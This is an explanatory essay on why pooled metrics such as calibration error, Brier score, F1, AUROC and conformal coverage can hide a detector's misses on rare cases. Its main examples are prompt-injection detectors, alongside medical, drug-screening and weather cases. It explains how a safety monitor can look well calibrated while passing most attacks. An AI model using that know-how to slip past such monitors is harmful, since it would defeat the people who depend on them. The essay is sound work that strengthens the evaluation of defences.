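Biswas highlights the larger Prompt-Guard model's results on harmful indirect attacks. Biswas says the model's pooled error of 0.062 would pass a standard calibration audit, but its attack-only error on the same scores is 0.907. Over the six indirect tests, the pooled error averages 0.146 and the attack-only error averages 0.915.

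In all six Prompt-Guard rows, the pooled error is almost equal to the base rate times the attack-only error. This follows from the formula for *N* · ECE. If nearly all the benign inputs score close to 0, they add almost nothing to the total, which is then roughly the sum of the attacks' distances from 1. Dividing that sum by *N* gives the base rate times the attack-only error. The pooled error therefore depends heavily on how many attacks the tester included. When the larger Prompt-Guard model was tested on harmful indirect attacks instead of direct ones, its attack-only error rose from 0.766 to 0.907, but its pooled error fell from 0.302 to 0.062 because the share of attacks fell from 40% to 7%.

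An auditor could have avoided the mistake of passing this detector by comparing its pooled error with the base rate. On the harmful indirect set, a detector that always answers 0 has an ECE of 0.072, so this detector's 0.062 is hardly better.

ProtectAI-v2 has a pooled error of 0.188 on the harmful indirect set, but the attacks can account for only 0.054 of that. The rest must come from the benign documents, whose average score has to be at least 0.14. ProtectAI-v2 looks three times worse than the larger Prompt-Guard model by pooled error, although it scored the attacks higher, at 0.24 on average compared with 0.09.

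Biswas also reports *severity*, the average confidence with which a detector passes the attacks it misses. It was between 0.99 and 1 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. These values are less striking given that Biswas set the thresholds very low, between 0.004 and 0.028. With a threshold of 0.004, the detector by definition passes every missed attack with confidence above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks' average scores were still two to thirty times lower than the thresholds. The indirect results also rest on a single collection of documents and, in the most quoted case, on 60 attacks.

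### The same pattern in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. One of them, MedFuse, combines health records with chest X-rays. Averaged over the conditions, its expected calibration error was 2.1% with all patients pooled, 49.2% for only those who had the condition, and 8.9% for only those who did not.

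A weighted average of the two class errors would lie between 8.9% and 49.2%, so weighting alone cannot explain a pooled error below both. The errors must also cancel, because the scores are too low for patients with the condition and too high for those without it. Much of this cancellation is expected, since even a calibrated model gives low scores to some sick patients. But it makes the pooled error a poor guide to how well the model scores those patients. Of the 25 conditions, "other upper respiratory disease" had the lowest pooled error, 0.68%, and the highest error among patients who had the condition, 92%.

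### Do the proposed replacements work?

Some recent criticism concerns how researchers estimate ECE. *V-ECE* (2026), for example, objects that existing estimators are not guaranteed to err on only one side of the true value. A better estimator would not solve the problem here. The invented detector has only two scores, each with its own bin, so 0.0086 is the exact ECE for these 10,000 inputs.

Changing the bins or their weights only partly helps. With ten bins of equal size and the missed attacks spread evenly, the ECE is 0.0078, slightly lower than before. Lane also describes an *imbalanced calibration error*, which gives small bins more weight when the classes are unequal. For the invented detector it is 0.21, high enough to clearly indicate a problem. Almost all of that error comes from the overconfident alarms, however. If the detector gave its alarms the correct score of 0.44, the measure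 would drop to 0.002, even though 60 attacks would still be hidden among 9,850 benign inputs.

Matsubara and colleagues replaced the gap with a statistical test. For each score, a binomial test checks whether the number of rare cases in the bin would be surprising if that score were the true probability. Their *test-based calibration error* (TCE) is the percentage of scores that fail. In the example, the 9,910 low-scoring inputs should contain about 20 attacks, give or take 4 or 5, but contain 60. The 90 alarms should include 85 or 86 attacks but include 40. Every score fails, so the TCE is 100%.

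The test corrects the problem of scale. In one simulation, the researchers trained a model at a base rate of 1% and tested it on data with no rare cases. Its ECE was 0.0094, lower than the 0.0138 of a well-calibrated model at a base rate of 50%. Its TCE was 95.5%, compared with 7.3% for the well-calibrated model. On real data about abalone (sea snails), a random forest had the lowest ECE of five models, 0.0127, but 34% of its scores failed the test, while a small neural network had an ECE of 0.0167 and only 4% of its scores failed.

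TCE, however, mixes the size of an error with the amount of data. Suppose 495 inputs score 0.002 and three of them are attacks. The score is too low by a factor of three, but it passes a test at the 5% level because three attacks could easily be chance. Conversely, Lane notes that with a large enough sample the test will reject any model, since no real dataset fits a theoretical distribution perfectly. A TCE of 100% can therefore mean that the scores are badly wrong or only slightly wrong.

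Martin-Maroto and colleagues instead penalise wrong verdicts by how confident they were. Their *Calibrated Size Ratio* (CSR) is

$$\text{CSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong verdicts}}\frac{1}{1-\text{confidence}_i}$$

If a classifier is calibrated, a share 1 − *c* of its verdicts with confidence *c* are wrong. The CSR counts each error as 1/(1 − *c*) and divides the total by the number of test cases, so a calibrated classifier has an expected CSR of 1. A value above 1 indicates overconfidence. In the example, each missed attack counts as 500 and each false alarm as 20, which gives (30,000 + 1,000) / 10,000 = 3.1. A calibrated classifier would be expected to reach the same total on a test set about three times as large. Missed attacks make up 97% of the total, but they raised the ECE by only 0.002.

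The paper also proves that, for any test with at least one wrong verdict, some assignment of confidences makes the ECE smaller than 1/*N* and the CSR arbitrarily large. The proof gives one wrong verdict a confidence extremely close to 1. A practical drawback of the CSR is that a single label can dominate it. If a detector gives an input a score of 0.0001 and someone has mislabelled that input as an attack, the mistake adds 1 to the CSR of a 10,000-case test.

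On 15 real datasets, the average CSR was 1.12 before any correction of the scores and over 300,000 after isotonic regression. This common correction fits a step function to fresh data and can push confidence to 1. The average is a poor guide to a typical dataset, but the CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on 10 of the 15.

Dilution also distorts CSR. With ten times as many benign inputs, the invented detector's CSR falls from 3.1 to 0.40, which would suggest that it is underconfident. Yet it still assigns a 95% chance of an attack to the inputs it flags, although only 7% of them are now attacks. The score of 0.002 it gives to passed inputs is now too high, so it is underconfident that they are benign, and this outweighs the overconfident alarms in the average.

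None of these measures separates a useful detector from one that ignores its input:

| Measure | Invented detector | Always answers 0 | Always answers 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0086 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Imbalanced calibration error | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0 |
| TCE | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CSR | 3.1 | Infinite | 1 |

The last column holds the best possible value in every row, for a detector that catches nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

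Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for errors that grouping inputs by score cannot reveal. A model may give two kinds of input the same score when that score is too high for one and too low for the other. In a simulation with three clusters of inputs, the errors of different clusters cancelled, so the ordinary reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. They trained a network to place inputs with similar errors close together, then estimated the error at each input by averaging the difference between label and score over its neighbours. On fresh data, these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

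This method needs the inputs as well as their scores, and it needs enough neighbours to average over, which is hard when a class is rare. In the example, a random group of 100 passed inputs contains 0.6 attacks on average, where the score implies 0.2, and that difference is too small to detect in a group of that size. The method could probably still find the 60 missed attacks if they resembled one another, for instance if most used the same trick. If they have little in common, their neighbours are nearly all benign and averaging hides them again.

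## Which other summary scores hide errors on the rare class?

A typical results table lists calibration error alongside other scores, usually accuracy, a squared or logarithmic error, the F1 score and the area under a curve. An unequal mix of classes distorts most of these other scores too.

### Accuracy, Brier score and log loss

Accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign inputs passed, weighted by class size. The invented detector catches 40% of the attacks and passes 99.5% of the benign inputs, so its accuracy is 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.995, or 98.9%. Calling every input benign gives 99.0%, just as never forecasting a tornado would have beaten Finley's accuracy. A much better detector can score even lower. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes a screening model with 94.9% accuracy that finds 80 of the 100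 rare cases among 10,000 and raises 495 false alarms.

The *Brier score* uses the scores instead of the verdicts. It is the mean squared distance between each score and the true label:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-y_i)^2$$

Each of the 60 missed attacks adds 0.998², or 0.996, to the sum, and each of the 50 false alarms adds 0.95², or 0.90. The other 9,890 inputs add 0.14 between them. Dividing the total of 105 by the 10,000 inputs gives a Brier score of 0.0105, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

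That looks excellent. But as Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, points out, a model that gives every case the base rate π has a Brier score of π − π². At a base rate of 1% this is 0.0099, so the detector does worse than a constant score of 0.01. The *Brier skill score* builds in the comparison:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

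A perfect detector has a skill of 1, the constant prediction has 0, and the invented detector has −0.06. With ten times as many benign inputs of the same kinds, the invented detector's Brier score halves to 0.0052, but its skill drops to −4.1.

The negative skill comes almost entirely from the overconfident alarms. If the detector's two scores matched the observed frequencies, 0.006 for passed inputs and 0.444 for alarms, its skill would be 0.17. Correcting only the alarm score would produce nearly all of that improvement. The Brier score depends very little on how confidently the detector passes an attack, because no single case can add more than 1 to the sum of squared errors. If the passed inputs scored 0.0002 instead of 0.002, the Brier score would rise only from 0.01050 to 0.01052.

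A model with a skill near 0 may still be useful. Hoessly lists the assumption that such a model is useless among five common misreadings. Suppose half of all inputs have a 0.5% chance of being an attack and the other half have a 1.5% chance. A model that gives every input its exact probability has an expected skill of only 0.0025, even though it separates two groups, one with three times the risk of the other.

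*Log loss* punishes confident misses much harder. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class:

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln s_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\bigr]$$

An attack that scores 0.002 has a log loss of 6.2, and one that scores 0.0002 has a log loss of 8.5. The invented detector's average log loss is 0.0544, and the missed attacks account for 68% of it. A constant score of 0.01 has a log loss of 0.0560, so the detector is slightly better than the constant by log loss, though slightly worse by Brier score. If the passed inputs scored 0.0002, the detector's log loss would rise to 0.0665, and it would be worse than the constant by both measures.

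Both measures are *strictly proper*, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected value. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider such measures useful for comparing models on the same dataset. But strictly proper measures can differ in how heavily they penalize a confident miss relative to a false alarm, as these two do. Log loss also becomes infinite if a single attack gets a score of exactly 0. Software usually replaces the 0 with a tiny number, and the average then depends on which number the programmers chose.

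### F1 depends on which class counts as positive

The *F1 score* combines precision with *recall*, the share of rare cases caught:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}$$

The invented detector has an F1 of 80 / (80 + 60 + 50), or 0.42, and a detector that labels everything benign has an F1 of 0. The formula leaves out benign inputs that the detector passes correctly, so a large number of them can't offset the missed attacks.

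F1 loses this protection if the tester treats the benign class as the positive one. The 9,850 benign inputs that the classifier passed then count as hits, and F1 is 0.994. Some papers report a "weighted F1", which averages the F1 scores of the two classes, weighted by class size, and is 0.989 here. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, swapping the classes raises F1 from 0.727 to 0.984 on the same table of results. An F1 score is hard to interpret unless the paper names the positive class and the averaging rule.

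F1 also doesn't measure how confident the detector was. Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 measures against two requirements, and F1 was the only one that failed both. The first is that a measure should have its best expected value when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The second is that it should either leave out the consequences of errors or account for them properly.

Some researchers prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between predicted and true labels. It stays the same if the positive and negative classes are swapped, and *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls it the most robust metric for imbalanced data in its field. But the base rate still affects it strongly. Baygin and colleagues considered a classifier that catches 80% of rare cases and flags 10% of benign ones, whatever the base rate. As the base rate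 fell from 50% to 0.1%, its MCC fell from 0.704 to 0.074 and its F1 from 0.842 to 0.016.

### The two areas under a curve

All verdict-based measures depend on a threshold. To avoid choosing one, researchers often summarise the results at every threshold with the area under a curve. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate. The area under it, AUC, is often written AUROC to distinguish it from AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall.

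The invented detector's AUROC is only 0.70, because 60% of the attacks tie with nearly all the benign inputs, and a tie counts as half a win. Researchers usually compute AUPRC as *average precision*, multiplying the precision at each distinct score by the recall gained there and adding up the results. Flagging only the inputs that score 0.95 gives a precision of 0.444 and a recall of 0.4. Flagging everything adds the remaining 0.6 of recall at a precision of 0.01. AUPRC is 0.4 × 0.444 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.18. Random scores would give an AUPRC close to the base rate, here 0.01.

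AUPRC, like AUROC, uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show how confidently a detector passes an attack. It also depends on the base rate, which AUROC does not. When Baygin and colleagues cut the base rate from 50% to 1% and kept the same score distributions, AUROC stayed at 0.866 while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

### Is AUPRC better when one class is rare?

Many papers say that AUROC can hide these errors. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, warns that the abundant normal samples may dominate it. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) traces the warning to a remark by Davis and Goadrich that ROC curves can look too optimistic when the classes are very unequal. Davis and Goadrich reasoned that many extra false alarms may barely change the false alarm rate. Their arithmetic is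 right. In the example, 100 more false alarms would raise the rate by one percentage point but cut precision from 44% to 21%.

Class imbalance did not inflate AUROC in simulations by Richardson and colleagues. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one rare case for every 1, 9 or 99 benign ones. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same at every ratio, while AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the base rate from AUPRC, dividing by it, and rescaling all failed to remove AUPRC's dependence on the base rate, because the size of that dependence varies with the quality of the classifier.

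McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, made the most detailed case against the common advice. They start by writing both areas in the same form. Take a random attack and set the threshold *t* at its score. Let FAR(*t*) be the false alarm rate at that threshold and *F*(*t*) the share of all inputs flagged. Averaging over the attacks gives

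$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\text{FAR}(t)\bigr],\qquad \text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FAR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

The second formula follows from Bayes' rule, since (1 − π) · FAR(*t*) / *F*(*t*) is the share of alarms that are false. Apart from the fixed base rate, the two formulas differ only in the division by *F*(*t*). Few inputs are flagged near the top of the ranking, so *F*(*t*) is small and false alarms there count for much more.

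McDermott and colleagues then consider a single ranking mistake, an attack ranked directly below a benign input, and ask how much each area gains from swapping the two. With 100 attacks and 9,900 benign inputs, any such swap raises AUROC by 1/990,000, or about 0.000001. The gain in AUPRC depends on where the swap happens. Moving an attack from second place to first raises the precision at that point from 0.5 to 1, which raises AUPRC by 0.005. Moving the 50th attack from place 5,001 to place 5,000 raises AUPRC by only 0.00000002.

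According to their theorem, correcting the higher-ranked of two mistakes always raises AUPRC more, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the ten highest-ranked inputs are benign, the next nine are attacks, the 20th is benign and the 21st is an attack. Moving the last attack from place 21 to 20 raises the precision at that attack by 0.024, while moving the first attack from 11 to 10 raises it by only 0.009. The rule holds whenever precision falls steadily down the ranking, as it usually does for a reasonable detector.

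The choice between AUROC and AUPRC should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the class is. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind. They also recommend it when it is important to avoid misses, as in cancer screening, because the cases that might be missed rank low. They recommend AUPRC when it is important to avoid false alarms and only the top of the ranking will be examined, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests.

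They also argue that AUPRC can favour groups in which the rare class is more common. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly keeping the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Selecting by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group, while selecting by AUROC improved both. But each group had only 100 cases, so the 1% group had about one rare case, and the result is weak evidence about real models. On four real datasets, results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate more as the difference grew.

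An automated search of 1.5 million papers and a manual search together found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing, and another 135 cited only papers that didn't make the claim. Habit also affects the choice of other metrics. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, found that metrics were chosen based on common practice in 24% of 138 image-analysis competitions.

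Some researchers still prefer AUPRC. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, uses average precision to select models because a screening tool works at the top of the ranked list. That reason is compatible with McDermott and colleagues' argument because it concerns how the tool is used. The review of antimicrobial resistance prefers AUPRC when resistant bacteria are rare but clinically critical. This preference is harder to defend because AUPRC gives the least weight to the resistant samples that a model ranks lowest and is most likely to miss. The review also recommends reporting both areas.

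Other papers criticise both AUROC and AUPRC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because most detections can be false even when the false alarm rate is small, and AUPRC because it doesn't limit the share of detections that are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on early oesophageal cancer, notes that neither score shows how much work false alarms create. Van Calster and colleagues see no reason to call AUROC misleading, but they agree that no AUROC value by itself makes a model useful.

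For example, if the AUROC is 0.99, the formula above implies that the average attack has 1% of the benign inputs ranked above it. At the site Axelsson imagined, with 50,000 benign events for every attack, that is 500 events. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) found that strong models of very rare events had AUROC values between 0.996 and 1.000, where differences in the third decimal can matter a great deal.

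The choice of summary score can change which method ranks best. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a comparison of methods that predict missing connections in networks, found that AUROC and AUPRC often ranked the methods quite differently on imbalanced tests. Richardson and colleagues suggest computing AUROC only up to a certain false alarm rate, such as 10%. The resulting score separates classifiers that differ at the top of the ranking and doesn't change with the base rate. But a 10% limit still allows 990 false alarms for the 100 attacks in the example. A tester who knows the false alarm rate the operator can tolerate can instead report the share of attacks caught at that rate.

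Another proposed fix rescales precision and recall by the base rate, π, before computing the area. *meval* (2025), which describes a software toolbox that includes this measure, gives the rescaled recall as (recall − π) / ((1 − π) · recall). The invented detector's recall of 0.4 becomes 0.985, which makes a 60% miss rate look negligible. The area also has to start at a recall equal to the base rate, 0.01, but the detector's recall is already 0.4 at its first threshold, so the curve has no starting point. According to the paper, this problem is to be expected in small, very unequal samples.

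### When attacks are the majority

The AUPRC of random scores is close to the base rate, so even a poor classifier can get a high AUPRC on a test set made mostly of attacks. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) describes a common image recognition test that treats one of ten classes of photograph as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Anomalies make up 90% of the cases, so random guessing has an AUPRC of about 0.90.

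In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 inputs, of which 88.2% were attacks. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model had an AUPRC of 0.920, only slightly above the 0.882 expected from random scores. Its AUROC was 0.757. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 1.2% of the attacks, hardly more than random flagging would. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 6.8% of the attacks and 10.0% of the benign inputs, so a flagged input was less likely to be an attack than an unflagged one.

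The areas under the curves also hid a difference between the two strongest detectors. These were GPT-5.5, which the researchers prompted to judge each input, and Jev, a model trained to give calibrated probabilities. GPT-5.5 had a higher AUROC (0.897 against 0.871) and a slightly higher AUPRC, but at a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 8.4% of the attacks and Jev caught 12.5%.

Temperature scaling cut the Prompt-Guard model's log loss from 5.06 to 1.10 and its Brier score from 0.817 to 0.439, but at the 0.5 threshold the model still missed the same 39,119 attacks. Even the best Brier score in the study, 0.163, was worse than the 0.104 that a constant score of 0.882, the share of attacks in the data, would get. That comparison is harsh, since a detector can hardly be expected to anticipate such a high share of attacks. Lan and colleagues warn against applying their pooled results to ordinary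 traffic. One benchmark supplied 36,075 of the 41,981 attacks but only 53 benign inputs, so the AUROC may partly reflect differences between benchmarks.

The invented detector shows how far the mixture alone can move each measure. In every column of this table it catches 40% of the attacks and flags 0.5% of the benign inputs, with the same scores as before. The figures in brackets are the best that a detector could get without looking at its input:

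| Measure | 0.1% attacks | 1% attacks | 88.2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% (99.9%) | 98.9% (99.0%) | 47.0% (88.2%) |
| Brier score | 0.0052 (0.0010) | 0.0105 (0.0099) | 0.529 (0.104) |
| Log loss | 0.021 (0.008) | 0.054 (0.056) | 3.31 (0.36) |
| F1, attacks positive | 0.13 (0.002) | 0.42 (0.02) | 0.57 (0.94) |
| AUROC | 0.70 (0.50) | 0.70 (0.50) | 0.70 (0.50) |
| AUPRC | 0.03 (0.001) | 0.18 (0.01) | 0.93 (0.88) |

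A benign majority makes accuracy, the Brier score and log loss look good, and an attack majority does the same for F1 and AUPRC. AUROC stays at 0.70 whichever class is larger, but it can't show that the alarms are overconfident or that, at a base rate of 1%, most of them are false.

### Average coverage can leave out the rare class

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set is designed to contain the true label in, say, 90% of cases. In the standard method, the developer takes a separate batch of labelled cases and computes, for each one, 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. This value is large when the classifier was badly wrong. The 90th percentile of these values, with a small correction for the size of the batch, becomes the cutoff *q*. For a new input, the set contains every label whose probability is at least 1 −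 *q*. With two classes, the set may contain one label, both, or neither.

The coverage guarantee holds for any classifier, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the labelled batch, but it applies only to the average over all cases. If 1% of cases are attacks, a 90% target allows 1,000 failures in 10,000 cases, of which only 100 are attacks. The prediction sets could therefore leave out the true label of every attack and still exceed the target.

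This happens to the invented detector. If the labelled batch has the same composition as the example, at least 90% of its values are 0.002, so *q* is 0.002 and a label enters the set only if its probability is at least 0.998. Every passed input gets the set {benign}. The alarms get an empty set, because their attack probability is only 0.95. Overall coverage is 98.5%, well above the target, but coverage of attacks is 0%.

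In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) trained a random forest on each of four drug discovery datasets and set a coverage target of 90%. Coverage of the rarer class fell short of the target by 0.6, 25.2 and 51.1 percentage points on three of the datasets, and by 85.8 points on the fourth, which they had held back as a check.

A simple identity links the shortfall to the class shares. If overall coverage is exactly on target, then

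$$\text{rare shortfall}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\text{common surplus}$$

where the surplus is how far coverage of the common class exceeds the target. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov present this as a way to predict the shortfall before training a model, but the surplus is itself a result of the test. What the class shares do give in advance is an upper limit. With a 90% target the surplus can't exceed 10 points, so the shortfall can't exceed ten times the ratio of the classes, or 90 points if that is smaller:

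| Dataset and task | Share of rarer class | Shortfall | Largest possible | Rare coverage after repair | Average set size, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE, blocks an enzyme | 46% | 0.6 | 11.9 | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| BBBP, crosses the blood–brain barrier | 23% | 25.2 | 32.6 | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Tox21, triggers a stress response | 16% | 51.1 | 51.8 | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| ClinTox, fails trials for toxicity | 8% | 85.8 | 90 | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

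On Tox21 and ClinTox the shortfall was nearly as large as it could be, though the ClinTox percentages are coarse because each test contained only about 28 toxic compounds. On BBBP, a graph neural network and a pretrained language model also fell well short, covering 63.3% and 72.4% of the rarer class. The usual summaries barely revealed these shortfalls. The random forest gave 95% of the BBBP compounds a single label and was right about 89.7% of those, but it was right only 58.4% of the time for the rarer class.

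The fix in the table is *class-conditional* (or Mondrian) conformal prediction, in which the developer computes a separate cutoff from the labelled cases of each class, so that each class has its own 90% target. This restored coverage of the rarer class on every dataset where it had collapsed, but it also made the prediction sets larger. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov call the increase modest, which is fair for BBBP. But on ClinTox the average set size was 1.75, so at least three-quarters of the compounds got both labels and a laboratory would still have to test them.

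The prediction sets grow even more for the invented detector. To cover 90% of the attacks, the attack cutoff has to admit inputs that score 0.002, so all 9,910 passed inputs get both labels and only the 90 alarms get one. The average set size rises from 0.99 to 1.99. The sets now cover every attack, but they leave 99% of the inputs undecided because the 60 missed attacks have the same score as 9,850 benign inputs.

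## Does checking confidence on the rare cases alone measure calibration?

Pooled averages hide the missed attacks because most inputs are benign. Biswas's attack-only error avoids this by leaving out the benign inputs. Its value of 0.62 for the invented detector seems to reflect the missed attacks far better than the pooled ECE of 0.0086.

A calibration check groups inputs by score, while the attack-only error is the average amount by which the scores of true attacks fall short of 1. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 inputs a score of 0.1, and 100 of them turn out to be attacks. The detector is perfectly calibrated at that score, yet each of the 100 attacks has an error of 0.9.

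### How high do true attacks score if the detector is calibrated?

Let *S* be the score of a random input and *Y* its label, 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign input. The mean score of the attacks is the average of *SY* over all inputs, divided by the base rate π. In a calibrated detector, a share *s* of the inputs that score *s* are attacks, so the average of *SY* equals the average of *S*². The mean score of a calibrated detector is π, so the average of *S*² is the variance of the scores plus π². This gives

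$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid Y=1]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[SY]}{\pi}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{\pi}=\pi+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\pi}$$

Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of π have a variance of at most π(1 − π), and they reach that maximum only if every score is 0 or 1. A calibrated detector with such scores gives attacks a mean score of 1 and never makes a mistake. Any other calibrated detector gives attacks a mean score below 1, so its attack-only error is above 0.

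The shortfall can be very large. So and Sham (2010) published a form of the identity in *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, where they calculated what genetic tests would achieve if the tests' risk estimates were correct. For a disease that affects 1% of people, a test with an AUC of 0.81 would give future patients a mean risk of only 3.4%, an error of 0.97. The test would still be useful, because the tenth of the population with the highest scores would contain 46% of the future patients.

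The same calculations show why comparing this error between detectors built for different base rates is risky. Type 1 diabetes has a lifetime risk of 0.66%, and a test using its known variants had an AUC of 0.75 and a mean risk among patients of 1.5%. Coronary artery disease has a lifetime risk of 34%, and the equivalent test had an AUC of 0.66 and a mean risk among patients of 39%. The diabetes test ranks people better, but its error on true cases is 0.99, compared with 0.61 for the heart test.

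### Recalibration makes the invented detector look worse

Recalibrating the invented detector replaces its two scores, 0.002 and 0.95, with the share of attacks observed at each, 0.00605 and 0.444. This brings the pooled ECE to 0. With the threshold lowered to 0.4, the detector still flags the same 90 inputs and misses the same 60 attacks.

The mean score of the attacks is now 0.6 × 0.00605 + 0.4 × 0.444, or 0.18. The identity gives the same result, since the variance of the scores is 0.00171 and 0.01 + 0.00171/0.01 is 0.18. The attack-only error has therefore risen from 0.62 to 0.82:

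| Detector | Pooled ECE | Attack-only error | Mean attack score minus mean benign score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0086 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.0105 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.0082 |
| Always answers 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

A tester who chose a detector by its error on attacks alone would prefer the original to the recalibrated one, and would rank a detector that calls everything an attack above both.

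Subtracting the benign inputs' mean score from the attacks' mean, as in the fourth column, gives zero for the detector that always answers 1. The original detector still does better than the recalibrated version, because its exaggerated scores raise the attacks' mean much more than the benign mean. Medical statisticians call this difference the *discrimination slope*, and they call the gain in slope from one model to another the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI). Recalibrating the invented detector gives an IDI of −0.20.

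A related measure, the net reclassification index (NRI), counts how often a new model raises the predicted risk for people who had the disease and lowers it for people who didn't. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) report in *Weighted Brier Score* that Hilden and Gerds showed a worse model can look better on both measures. Pepe, Fang and colleagues proved in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that a miscalibrated model can get a positive NRI from an uninformative marker.

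These measures are still in use. *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality* describes a neural network that predicted about twice as many deaths after heart attacks as occurred. It still showed "excellent improvement" in NRI and IDI over the language model Llama-3, though no significant improvement over another model, Qwen-2. Its inflated risk estimates may have helped it against Llama-3, but we can't tell from this comparison.

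### The forecaster's dilemma

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is best only when the detector reports the true probability. (If other reports can score as well as the true probability but not better, the measure is merely *proper*.) If an input has probability *p* of being an attack and the detector reports *s*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*², which is smallest when *s* = *p*.

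Now suppose a tester cares more about attacks and multiplies their errors by a weight *w*. The expected error becomes *wp*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*², which is smallest at

$$s=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

If the rare cases are given weight *w*, the report that scores best has *w* times the true odds. With a weight of 99, a detector scores best by reporting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.01. Dropping the benign inputs is equivalent to giving the rare cases infinite weight, so the best report is always 1.

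Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe the general problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, and forecasters then do best by reporting their true probabilities multiplied by the same weight and rescaled. The dilemma arises when the public judges forecasters only after a disaster, because always predicting disaster becomes worthwhile and honest forecasters look incompetent.

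To demonstrate this, they simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome, and an "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster was off by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the perfect forecaster.

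The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In further simulations of probability forecasts, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme outcomes alone when these were highly predictable. Similarly, the better a calibrated attack detector separates the classes, the closer its error on attacks alone is to 0.

Real forecasts showed the effect as well. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters and volatility could change over time did best over all quarters. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, the simplest model beat it every time. All four models even seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

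Weather researchers are arguing about the same problem. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) criticises recent studies that scored AI forecasts only when an extreme event occurred, because this method does not penalise false alarms. *Beyond the record* (2026) responds to a global assessment that used errors on record-breaking weather to conclude that AI models are structurally limited. The paper objects that even a perfect forecast of the average will underestimate events selected for being extreme.

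AI weather models look better on scores that count every day. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) used the Brier score to assess forecasts of whether the temperature would break the record. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI model WeatherNext2 scored 10% better three days ahead than the IFS, a leading physics-based model. The change of score may not fully explain this more favourable result, because the earlier concerns were about single-value forecasts and these models give probabilities. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored single-value forecasts by the information they contain, with extra weight on extremes, and its results for record-breaking events also favour AI.

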